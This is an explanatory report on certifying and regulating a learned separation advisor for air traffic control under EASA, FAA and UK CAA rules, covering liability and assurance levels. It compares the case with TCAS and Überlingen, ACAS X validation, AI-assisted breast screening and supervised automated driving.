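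EASA's second proposal will apply the general standards to individual areas of aviation. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* gave 2026 as the planned year for it. In its terms of reference, EASA lists the laws it may amend, including those on air traffic services, ground equipment and controllers' licences. Developers of an advisor can therefore see the general requirements but not yet how they will fit into air traffic rules.

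Regulation of reinforcement learning is further behind. EASA left it out of Issue 2 for a later update, and according to 120magl, NPA 2025-07 also concentrates on supervised and unsupervised learning. The draft Issue 3, which EASA (2026) released in June with comments due by 12 August, adds reinforcement learning and Level 3. Only this draft covers a policy like the 2023 one. A model that imitates controllers' recorded solutions uses supervised learning, so it fits the existing guidance. This gives developers a regulatory reason to prefer imitation, although such a model would still need a separate safety check.

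An industry process standard, numbered ED-324 and ARP6983, is meant to fill in the technical detail. It is the work of a joint group on machine learning in aeronautics from EUROCAE and SAE, European and American bodies that write aviation standards. The group is known as WG-114 in Europe and G-34 in America. EASA wrote in Issue 2 that it would complete its list of acceptable methods partly as this work progressed. Such a standard could set out how developers should document their data, training and tests, but it could not show how often controllers would accept an unsafe turn with half a minute to decide.

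Existing equipment rules also apply. EASA's *NPA 2025-10* (2025) proposes updates to the specifications for air traffic ground equipment. An advisor would probably need a certificate from EASA itself, because European law requires one for equipment that controllers use to separate aircraft. The air traffic service would also have to assess the whole change, including procedures and staff.

The EU AI Act, a general law in force since August 2024, affects air traffic control mainly through aviation rules. It sets requirements for high-risk AI systems on matters such as data, record-keeping, human oversight and robustness. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation law so that future aviation rules take those requirements into account. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response, starting with the aviation areas that Article 108 identifies.

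The 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, moves machinery towards a similar arrangement. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, explain that the amendment removed machinery from the Act's directly applicable high-risk rules and gave the European Commission until August 2028 to put AI safeguards into machinery law. They object that technical standards cannot replace legal protection in the meantime. Aviation has a similar but smaller gap until EASA finishes its second proposal, though existing aviation safety law still covers an advisor.

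The amendment also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). EASA's timetable matters more for a separation advisor than either date.

### The American and British approaches

The FAA has no equivalent of EASA's levels for air traffic systems, but its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out principles. The FAA distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which keep changing, and it favours introducing AI in small steps. It also warns against describing AI as if it were a person, because responsibility belongs to the people who design and use it.

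The FAA's *Safety Management System Manual* (2026) describes the general safety process that a change to American air traffic control goes through. A panel assesses and documents the risks, managers approve the document and accept the remaining risk, and later audits check the results. For an advisor, one hazard would be that a controller issues an unsafe clearance because the system proposed it. The panel would have to judge how likely and how severe the result could be, then decide what would reduce the risk.

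This process can handle a learned advisor without new legislation, and it covers the controller and the equipment together. Its weakness is that its result depends heavily on the panel's estimate of how often controllers would catch unsafe advice. If the panel simply assumed that they nearly always would, the estimate could be badly wrong even with all the paperwork complete.

The FAA has guidance on designing such tools. *Human Factors Guidance for the Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Smith et al., 2025) is written for safety-critical work in air traffic control, traffic flow and maintenance, and it covers systems that recommend plans. Such guidance can prevent some design mistakes before an experiment, but it does not define the results a tool must achieve to pass.

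Britain is no longer an EASA member, so the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) sets its own requirements. The CAA's 2024 strategy for regulating AI follows the British government's five general principles: safety and robustness, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way to contest decisions. On their own, these principles are much less specific than EASA's objectives about the evidence a developer needs.

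The British and European regulators have also worked together. Innaxis, a Spanish research institute, describes a project with the CAA's consultancy arm and AESA, the Spanish regulator, on regulating AI-based digital assistants. EASA staff joined its opening workshop in February 2023. Project Bluebird's trainee exam, which follows the CAA's requirements for controllers, is still the most concrete British test of a machine's separation decisions, but passing it would not amount to approval.

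### Who answers for a bad clearance

EASA considers that users of Level 1 and Level 2 systems remain accountable for the operation, as they are now. A controller who accepts a bad advisory would therefore be accountable for the clearance. EASA expects Level 3 systems to need separate treatment because authority passes to the system at that level.

Who is accountable for an operation and who is legally at fault are separate questions. Suppose an advisor proposes a turn that is unsafe only because its wind forecast is wrong, and the controller's display uses the same forecast. Even a competent controller could not have found the error, so it is more useful to ask about the developer and the air traffic service. The controller's conduct would matter much more if the turn pointed straight at another aircraft on the display and the controller had a minute to look.

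European rules on reporting aviation incidents include "just culture", under which staff should not be punished for honest mistakes consistent with their training and experience, but can be punished for gross negligence or deliberate violations. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive counts software as a product, so people injured in an accident might also have a claim against the developer of a defective advisor. Who finally pays would depend on national law and the evidence in the records.

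Suppose a controller rejects an advisory for a safe turn and chooses a climb instead, and the aircraft then lose separation. The recording would show that the safe turn had been on the screen, so the rejection would look negligent in hindsight, even though the controller is there to reject advice that seems wrong. If air traffic services treated a wrong rejection as worse than a wrong acceptance, controllers would have a reason to accept doubtful advice to protect themselves. Investigators should therefore ask whether the climb was reasonable given what the controller knew, regardless of what the computer had proposed.

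In a working paper, the international federation of controllers' associations, IFATCA (2025), raised but did not settle a question about a controller whom a machine advises or even compels to act: "what liability and skills will they have?" IFATCA's *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machines System working group (JCHMS WG)* (2026) describes draft guidance, first presented to members in 2024, on working with such systems.

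Licensing links controllers' skill to their responsibility. In another paper, IFATCA (2025) discusses licensing controllers for a particular computer system instead of a particular area, partly to relieve staff shortages. In its roadmap, SESAR also expects competence to depend less on specific sectors. Such controllers would be easier to move between areas, but they might know less about local traffic and so have less basis for challenging the advisor. It would be hard to justify holding them responsible for errors that only local experience would reveal.

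The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes a firmer position on authority. It told Halldale that human operators must remain the only decision-makers, with "full oversight and ultimate responsibility always", and cautioned against giving AI even limited authority in safety-critical work. This gives the same person authority and responsibility, which is fair only if they have enough time and information to use that authority.

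Pham, Ali and colleagues, in *Human-AI Hybrid Paradigm for Collaborative Air Traffic Management Systems*, likewise want the controller to accept, reject or modify each suggestion and to remain accountable, though they warn of over-reliance. Ståhl and Romani, who write about workers in general, would place more responsibility on those who design, manufacture and deploy the technology. Their example is a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person and keeps no record that could show why. A comparable record for a separation advisor would include each proposal, how long the controller saw it, what the display showed and the clearance that followed.

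### Whether the controller's decision lowers the assurance level

Regulators demand more evidence for software whose failure could do more harm. European air traffic software has four software assurance levels (SWALs), of which SWAL 1 is the strictest. In Issue 2, EASA wrote that it would at first accept supervised learning only in components with no items at SWAL 1 or 2, and unsupervised learning only at SWAL 4. According to 120magl, NPA 2025-07 also excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic.

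Developers therefore have a strong reason to argue for a lower software assurance level. Bad separation advice could at worst lead to a collision, but only if a controller accepted it. The argument has a sound basis because ED-153, EUROCAE's guidance on air traffic software, bases the level on both the severity of an effect and the likelihood that a software failure would lead to it. A controller who reliably stops bad advice reduces that likelihood.

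How much credit the controller deserves depends on the time available. Let *q* be the share of unsafe proposals that arrive too late for a proper check. If controllers accept a share *m*₁ of the unsafe proposals they have time to check and *m*₂ of the late ones, the overall share they accept is

$$m = (1-q)\,m_1 + q\,m_2$$

Suppose the safety case allows one unsafe clearance per 10,000 proposals, *m*₁ is 10% and *m*₂ is 90%. The acceptable share of unsafe advice then falls quickly as *q* rises.

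| Unsafe proposals that arrive too late to check | Unsafe proposals accepted | Unsafe advice the safety case can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 25% | 30% | 1 in 3,000 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 in 5,000 |
| All | 90% | 1 in 9,000 |

A controller who has enough time to check the advice makes it ten times safer, but if there is too little time, the advisor has to be almost as safe as if it sent its clearances directly to pilots. The same reasoning applies to the software's assurance level, which governs how rigorously developers build and test the software and does not correspond to a fixed failure rate.

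Even rare late proposals can cause this problem. If 5% of proposals arrive late, but each is 19 times as likely to be unsafe as the others, they account for half of the unsafe proposals. This could easily happen, because late conflicts often come from wrong predictions and leave fewer safe manoeuvres.

EASA's 2026 paper applies a similar principle to AI tools that approved organisations use in their work. A tool may not need its own qualification if people fully and independently verify its output, but it does if they rely on the output without that check. A controller who accepts a recommended turn because there is no time to examine it is relying on the advisor in this way.

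Developers could limit the advisor instead of asking regulators to assume that controllers are careful. They could define the operational domain to exclude any proposal that would stop being safe before the controller had finished checking it. In the earlier head-on example, the advisor could show the 20-degree turn, which stayed sufficient for more than two minutes, but not the 10-degree turn, which left only 25 seconds. The experiments would then have to measure *m*₁ with the shortest time that the rule permits, since results from controllers who had five minutes would be weak evidence about those who had one.

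The safety case could also rely more on a separate checking program. EASA does not currently allow developers to lower the assurance level of items inside an AI component, so a checker placed there would not relax the network's requirements. A conventional checker outside the component might justify a lower level for the advisor, if developers built the checker to the stricter level and showed that it did not share the advisor's errors.

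The draft Issue 3 may offer another route. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA proposes that the assurance level could be lowered by one for a system with a proven "net safety benefit". An EASA board would judge each case, and the reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures. The draft also allows evidence from shadow operations, or silent running. But silent running includes no decisions by controllers, so it could not prove a benefit that depends on controllers catching the advisor's mistakes.

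When an advisor proposes manoeuvres in the last two minutes before a conflict, the controller's formal right to decide is a poor reason for regulators to assess it less strictly. They should assess its advice as if every proposal became a clearance, unless experiments under the same time pressure show that controllers reject the unsafe ones.

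## Evidence from other supervised systems

Regulators have almost no experience of learned separation advice, but they have worked for decades with other systems in which a machine advises or acts and a person should catch its mistakes, including cockpit collision avoidance, breast screening and automated driving. In all three, problems that the first tests had missed appeared once the systems were in use.

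### How TCAS advises pilots

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a last resort for when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart. It works independently of equipment on the ground and advises the pilots directly. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) describes how it detects threats and alerts the pilots. Once a second, TCAS sends a radio query to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their altitude, and calculates their range from the time each reply takes. It then projects its own aircraft and the others forward in straight lines. If a collision could occur within 20 to 48 seconds, depending on altitude, the pilots hear "traffic, traffic". A resolution advisory such as "climb, climb" follows 15 to 35 seconds before the predicted collision.

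TCAS chooses the advisory by simulating a climb and a descent. Each begins after five seconds, to allow for the pilot's reaction time, and builds up to 1,500 feet a minute. TCAS picks the direction that leaves more vertical distance between the aircraft, then the smallest change of vertical speed that leaves enough distance. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that one pilot climbs and the other descends. TCAS never advises a turn, because it can't measure the other aircraft's bearing accurately enough.

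The pilot flies the manoeuvre and remains responsible for it, but five seconds leaves no time for the kind of check a controller can make several minutes ahead.

EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) describes how TCAS came into use. Prototypes first flew on two Boeing 727s in scheduled service, with displays that only trained observers could see, an early form of silent running. After an airliner and a light aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986, Congress required large aircraft to carry the system. Airlines began using it in 1990, and monitoring led to several revisions over the next decade, largely to reduce unnecessary alerts.

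### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had working TCAS units. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation agency BFU, reconstructs the last minute before the collision.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
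|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS announces traffic in both cockpits |
| 43 | The controller instructs the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; both aircraft begin to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction, and the Tupolev crew acknowledges it |
| 22 | TCAS advises the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller does not hear it |
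| 8 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb, and the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. Their operations manual supported the captain by giving air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. International rules on the subject were incomplete and partly contradictory.

Before the 2002 Überlingen mid-air collision, the Zurich controller was working two positions alone while his colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance had switched off his visual short-term conflict alert, and his display did not show that it was off. Controllers in Karlsruhe received their own alert more than two minutes before the collision, but they could not warn him because his telephone lines were down.

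TCAS could in principle have reversed its advice and told the Boeing to climb, but Kuchar and Drumm explain that two rules prevented this. The Tupolev's unit had priority over the Boeing's, and it calculated that its "climb" advice would still work because it assumed the crew was following it. Even if the Boeing's unit had had priority, another rule blocked reversals while the aircraft were within 100 feet of each other vertically. A learned advisor would make the same mistake if it treated a rejected manoeuvre as flown.

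After the accident, researchers identified ten European cases, including Überlingen, in which one aircraft moved against its advisory, TCAS did not reverse the advisories, and a collision or near miss followed. EUROCONTROL estimated that such situations arose more than 50 times a year in Europe and could cause a collision every four years. Version 7.1 of TCAS corrected the reversal logic and became compulsory in Europe in December 2015, more than 13 years after the accident.

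### A clear rule, imperfectly followed

The BFU recommended in October 2002 that pilots follow a cockpit resolution advisory whatever the controller says, unless doing so is too dangerous. According to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) adopted that priority in November 2003. The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* also bars the controller from trying to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict".

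The rule removed the contradiction, but not every pilot complied. Kuchar and Drumm analysed responses to "climb" advisories around Boston between June 2005 and January 2006. Only 13% of the pilots reacted as quickly and strongly as TCAS assumes. Another 63% manoeuvred in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and 24% went the opposite way. Some had probably seen the other aircraft and judged the advice unnecessary. In the *TCAS RA Survey*, pilots reported not following about 11% of advisories, most often for that reason. Using European radar recordings, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) found that pilots still often flew advisories incorrectly.

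These figures show why a safety case should not assume a response rate. TCAS gives a one-word command that pilots are trained and legally required to obey, yet few of the Boston pilots responded as the designers had assumed. Controllers who are free to reject advice will vary more in their responses.

A separation advisor also must not interfere with TCAS. Suppose it shows a proposal 80 seconds before a predicted collision. If the controller takes 32 seconds to send the clearance and the pilot takes 15 seconds to act, the aircraft starts to respond with 33 seconds left, when a cockpit resolution advisory may already be sounding. The advisor should therefore stop making proposals well before a resolution advisory could sound. It should also receive cockpit advisories automatically, because at Überlingen the controller never learned of them. The BFU recommended that aircraft transmit them to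 controllers.

### Computing ACAS X

TCAS is hard to improve because it consists of many interacting rules. As *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* explains, a change to one rule can affect collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that are hard to predict. For TCAS's successor, ACAS X, engineers specified what the system should achieve and used a computer to work out the advice.

Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, describe the method, which they developed at the laboratory that later proposed the learned separation advisor. It starts from a Markov decision process, as reinforcement learning does. A state describes the two aircraft's relative position and motion, and an action is an advisory or silence. A near mid-air collision has a large cost, while an advisory, a reversal or a demand for a faster climb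 has a small one. Dynamic programming then finds the lowest expected cost *J* from each state *s*:

$$J(s) = \min_a \left[ c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, J(s') \right]$$

Here *c* is the immediate cost of action *a*, and *P* is the probability that it leads to state *s*′. The computer starts at the moment of possible collision, where the costs are known, and works backwards one step at a time.

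Suppose a near collision carries a penalty of 1 and an advisory carries a penalty of 0.01. If an advisory would cut the chance of a near collision from 3% to 0.5%, it would lower the expected total penalty from 0.03 to 0.015, so the system should give it. If an advisory would cut the chance from 0.8% to 0.1%, it would raise the expected total penalty from 0.008 to 0.011, so the system should wait.

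The calculation covered as many as 10 million states, took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. In flight, the system estimates every second how likely each possible current state is and uses the table to choose an advisory. Some results surprised engineers who had worked on TCAS for years. For example, when two aircraft are at almost the same altitude, the best action may be to wait briefly and see which one ends up higher.

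### Simulation, flight tests and standards

Kochenderfer and colleagues tested the table on four kinds of encounter:

- more than 100,000 recorded encounters that had triggered TCAS;
- artificial encounters from a statistical model of American traffic;
- special procedures, such as approaches to parallel runways, with pilot and controller errors added;
- unlikely but difficult encounters designed to stress the system.

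Engineers adjusted the system over six rounds of these tests. In the 2012 results, the risk ratio was 0.0896 with TCAS and 0.0480 with ACAS X, which also gave 40% fewer alerts. But ACAS X gave 38% more advisories than TCAS on parallel approaches, because the engineers had left these approaches out of the model used to optimise its table.

The FAA planned the first flight test for 2013, with a prototype flying prearranged encounters against other aircraft. The test was meant to confirm that the software behaved as it had in simulation, ran on real equipment and gave advice that crews found acceptable. The collision risk was too small to measure in a few dozen encounters.

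European planners repeated much of the validation. The SESAR Joint Undertaking reports 17 fast-time simulations and one real-time simulation. For EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022), analysts used more than 12 million flight hours of radar data to build a model of European encounters. They then simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours, or 400 years of the world's jet traffic at present levels.

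ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for airliners, improved safety by 16% to 24% over TCAS when pilots followed its advice, and by about 47% when one pilot did not. It also issued about 60% fewer cockpit resolution advisories. The 47% gain is the most relevant result for a separation advisor because it shows that designers can plan for a person who does not follow the advice.

The analysts also found that TCAS was slightly more effective than ACAS Xa between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system. ACAS Xa gave advisories in only 85% of very close encounters, compared with 97% for TCAS, though the analysts found no harm from this in simulations. They recommended accepting ACAS Xa and monitoring it in service, since future traffic could pose risks that the model did not include.

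Approval took much longer than the calculation. The FAA began funding the research in 2009. In 2019, EUROCAE's *ED-256 Ch. 1 "MOPS for ACAS Xa with ACAS Xo functionality"* corrected problems manufacturers had found when they first built equipment to the standard. The FAA's equipment standard took effect in February 2020, and ICAO accepted the system in November 2022. In March 2025, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* allowed it in Europe as an alternative to TCAS.

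### What carries over to a neural network

Most of the testing would also work for a neural network, because replayed encounters, statistical traffic models, stress tests and comparison with the existing system don't depend on how an advisor chooses its advice. The tests would be difficult to scale up, however. EUROCONTROL's encounters begin about a minute before the aircraft are closest, and most involve two aircraft. A separation advisor would need tests that run for 15 minutes or more in a full sector, with a controller who also gives instructions. EUROCONTROL could build its model from millions of hours of recorded flights, but no comparable record exists of controllers responding to a learned advisor.

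The table itself can't be used for a whole sector because it would be too large. Five inputs with 25 possible values each make about 10 million combinations, ten such inputs make about 95 trillion, and the 2023 policy has far more than ten. Dynamic programming finds the best action, according to the model, for every state in the table's grid, and engineers can plot the results and look for odd ones. Reinforcement learning estimates good actions from the situations that arise in training and gives no such guarantee for other situations.

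Developers can freeze a trained network and distribute identical copies, much as manufacturers load the same ACAS X table. They can sometimes also prove that the network has certain properties. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified several properties of networks used in place of the tables in ACAS Xu, the version for drones. Each of those networks had only five inputs and 300 hidden units, so the result is encouraging for a small checking network but not yet for a full policy.

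### Breast screening: outcomes after adoption

Radiologists who read screening mammograms have more time than pilots and can ask a colleague. Many European programmes require two radiologists to read each examination. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the process in Germany, where the two work independently and a consensus conference may settle doubtful cases.

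American clinics usually have one radiologist read each screening mammogram. From the late 1990s, many added computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on the image. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first such system in 1998, based mainly on tests with selected images. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, began to pay extra for it, and by 2008 radiologists used it for about three-quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

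Later, large studies of ordinary practice found no clear benefit from computer-aided detection. Fenton, Taplin and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, followed 43 clinics. After seven of them adopted the software, the share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by about a fifth, with no clear gain in cancers found. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) examined 625,625 digital mammograms in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*. Radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it.

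Neither study assigned women at random, so differences between clinics or patients could explain part of the results. The studies are still strong evidence against a large benefit. Software that marks cancers well in a test does not necessarily improve its users' decisions.

### The MASAI trial

In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, Swedish researchers randomly assigned women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read examinations with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists also saw the AI's findings, so the trial tested the software, the display and the new division of work together.

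*Augmentation or erosion?* gives the interim results for the first 80,033 women. With AI support, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. In the later results in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI support and 5.0 without it, and radiologists using AI had 44% less reading.

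Some of the additional cancers found with AI support might never have caused harm, so the final analysis counted interval cancers, which appear between one screening and the next and include some that the readers missed. There were 12% fewer with AI support, but chance could explain the difference, and the trial was designed only to test whether AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse. It showed that this arrangement can remove much of the second reading without an apparent loss of safety, but did not establish that it reduces interval cancers.

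The trial's result applies to version 1.7 of Transpara, the software it used. In a Norwegian comparison, version 2.1 gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7, but did no better on interval cancers. An update can therefore change which examinations get a second reader. Retraining a separation advisor could likewise change which conflicts it handles badly, even if its average performance improves.

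In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how radiologists perform when the AI is wrong about a particular mammogram, which MASAI does not show. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, and made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct grade 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

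The effect was smaller among experts but still large, even without time pressure. The numbers may not apply to routine screening, because nearly a quarter of the suggestions were wrong and no patient's care depended on the answers. But they show that a supervised system can improve results overall even when people follow much of its bad advice.

Hiding the AI's result from people while they form their own judgment prevents it from influencing them. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the examination went to a consensus conference even when neither radiologist had flagged it. Having the radiologists read without the AI's result resembles asking a controller to plan before seeing the advice.

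### Cars with a watching driver

Unlike a recommender, a driver assistance system acts before the human decides. It steers and brakes the car by itself, and the driver has to notice a mistake and take over. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles and do not need to show regulators beforehand that drivers will keep watching.

Investigators have repeatedly found that some people supervising automated systems stop paying attention. In March 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot steered out of its lane in Mountain View, California, and hit a barrier at about 71 miles an hour. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2020 that the driver was probably distracted by a game on his phone. In 2024, the American road safety regulator closed a wider investigation of Autopilot. In 59 of the crashes it examined, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard for at least five seconds, which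 was enough time to respond, but many drivers were no longer watching. In 19 of those crashes, the hazard was visible for ten seconds or more.

Professional supervision can also fail. In March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but did not correctly predict her path. The safety driver was looking at her phone for most of that time. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one some months earlier, and it switched off the car's original emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. The NTSB blamed the driver's inattention but also criticised Uber's supervision of its drivers and its weak measures against complacency.

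Waymo, Google's sister company, chose to remove the driver. Its engineers had tested a driver-assistance system with Google employees and stopped after seeing people lose attention, including one who fell asleep. Waymo then tested its cars with trained safety drivers and opened a driverless service to the public in Arizona in 2020.

Safety drivers also keep errors out of the crash record, because they take over before a crash. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) therefore simulated what each car would have done if the driver had not intervened. They counted 47 contacts with other vehicles, people or objects, 18 on the road and 29 in the simulations. A count of real contacts alone would leave out the errors that drivers caught, just as a record of accepted advice leaves out the advice that controllers rejected.

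Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) later studied 56.7 million miles driven by Waymo cars with nobody at the wheel, up to January 2025. They found about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than for human drivers in the same areas. The researchers work for Waymo, but the difference is too large to dismiss for that reason. The miles are too few to reveal much about deaths, because at the American average of roughly one death per 80 million miles, fewer than one would be expected with human drivers over that distance.

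### Which differences matter for air traffic control

| | Cockpit collision avoidance | Breast screening | Driver assistance | Separation advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Pilot, with a duty to comply | Radiologist | Car, unless the driver overrides it | Controller |
| Time available | About 5 seconds | Minutes, or days for a difficult case | Often a few seconds | From under a minute to several minutes |
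| Second opinion | None in time | Another radiologist | Usually none | A colleague or checking program, if there is time |
| When the truth is known | Within a minute | Weeks, or up to about two years for a missed cancer | At once if there is a crash | Minutes for accepted advice; only by simulation for rejected advice |
| How rare the outcome is | One collision per 650 million flight hours | About 5 cancers per 1,000 women | One death per 80 million miles | Collisions equally rare; losses of separation more common |

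A separation advisor moves between these columns as the time left to act shrinks. With eight minutes left, the controller can question a proposal much as a radiologist questions a mark on an image, but with one minute left, the controller is closer to a pilot with TCAS. ACAS X is the better model for testing such late advice. The system should be tested mainly on its own, with simulated people who respond slowly or not at all.

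A live trial can detect changes only in outcomes that are common enough. The interim analysis of MASAI included about 450 cancers, enough to compare two ways of reading mammograms. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* puts the present rate of mid-air collisions between jets at about one per 650 million flight hours, or one every eight or nine years worldwide. No live trial of an advisor could detect a change in that rate. An air traffic service could compare randomly chosen shifts with and without the advisor, but it could measure only more common outcomes and would need simulation to link those to collisions.

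Supervisors in these fields also get different feedback. Radiologists eventually learn from a biopsy or later diagnosis whether many of their decisions were right. Controllers rarely learn whether advice was right, and drivers who look away from the road usually arrive safely, which reinforces the habit.

Of these differences, the second opinion is the easiest for managers to remove. At Überlingen, the second controller was resting, and in Tempe, Uber had removed the second operator. Both changes seemed harmless until the accidents. The MASAI researchers also removed the second radiologist from most readings, but they tested the effect of doing so and kept two radiologists for the highest-risk examinations. An air traffic service that wants to use an advisor to run sectors with fewer controllers should test the smaller team in the same way before changing the roster.
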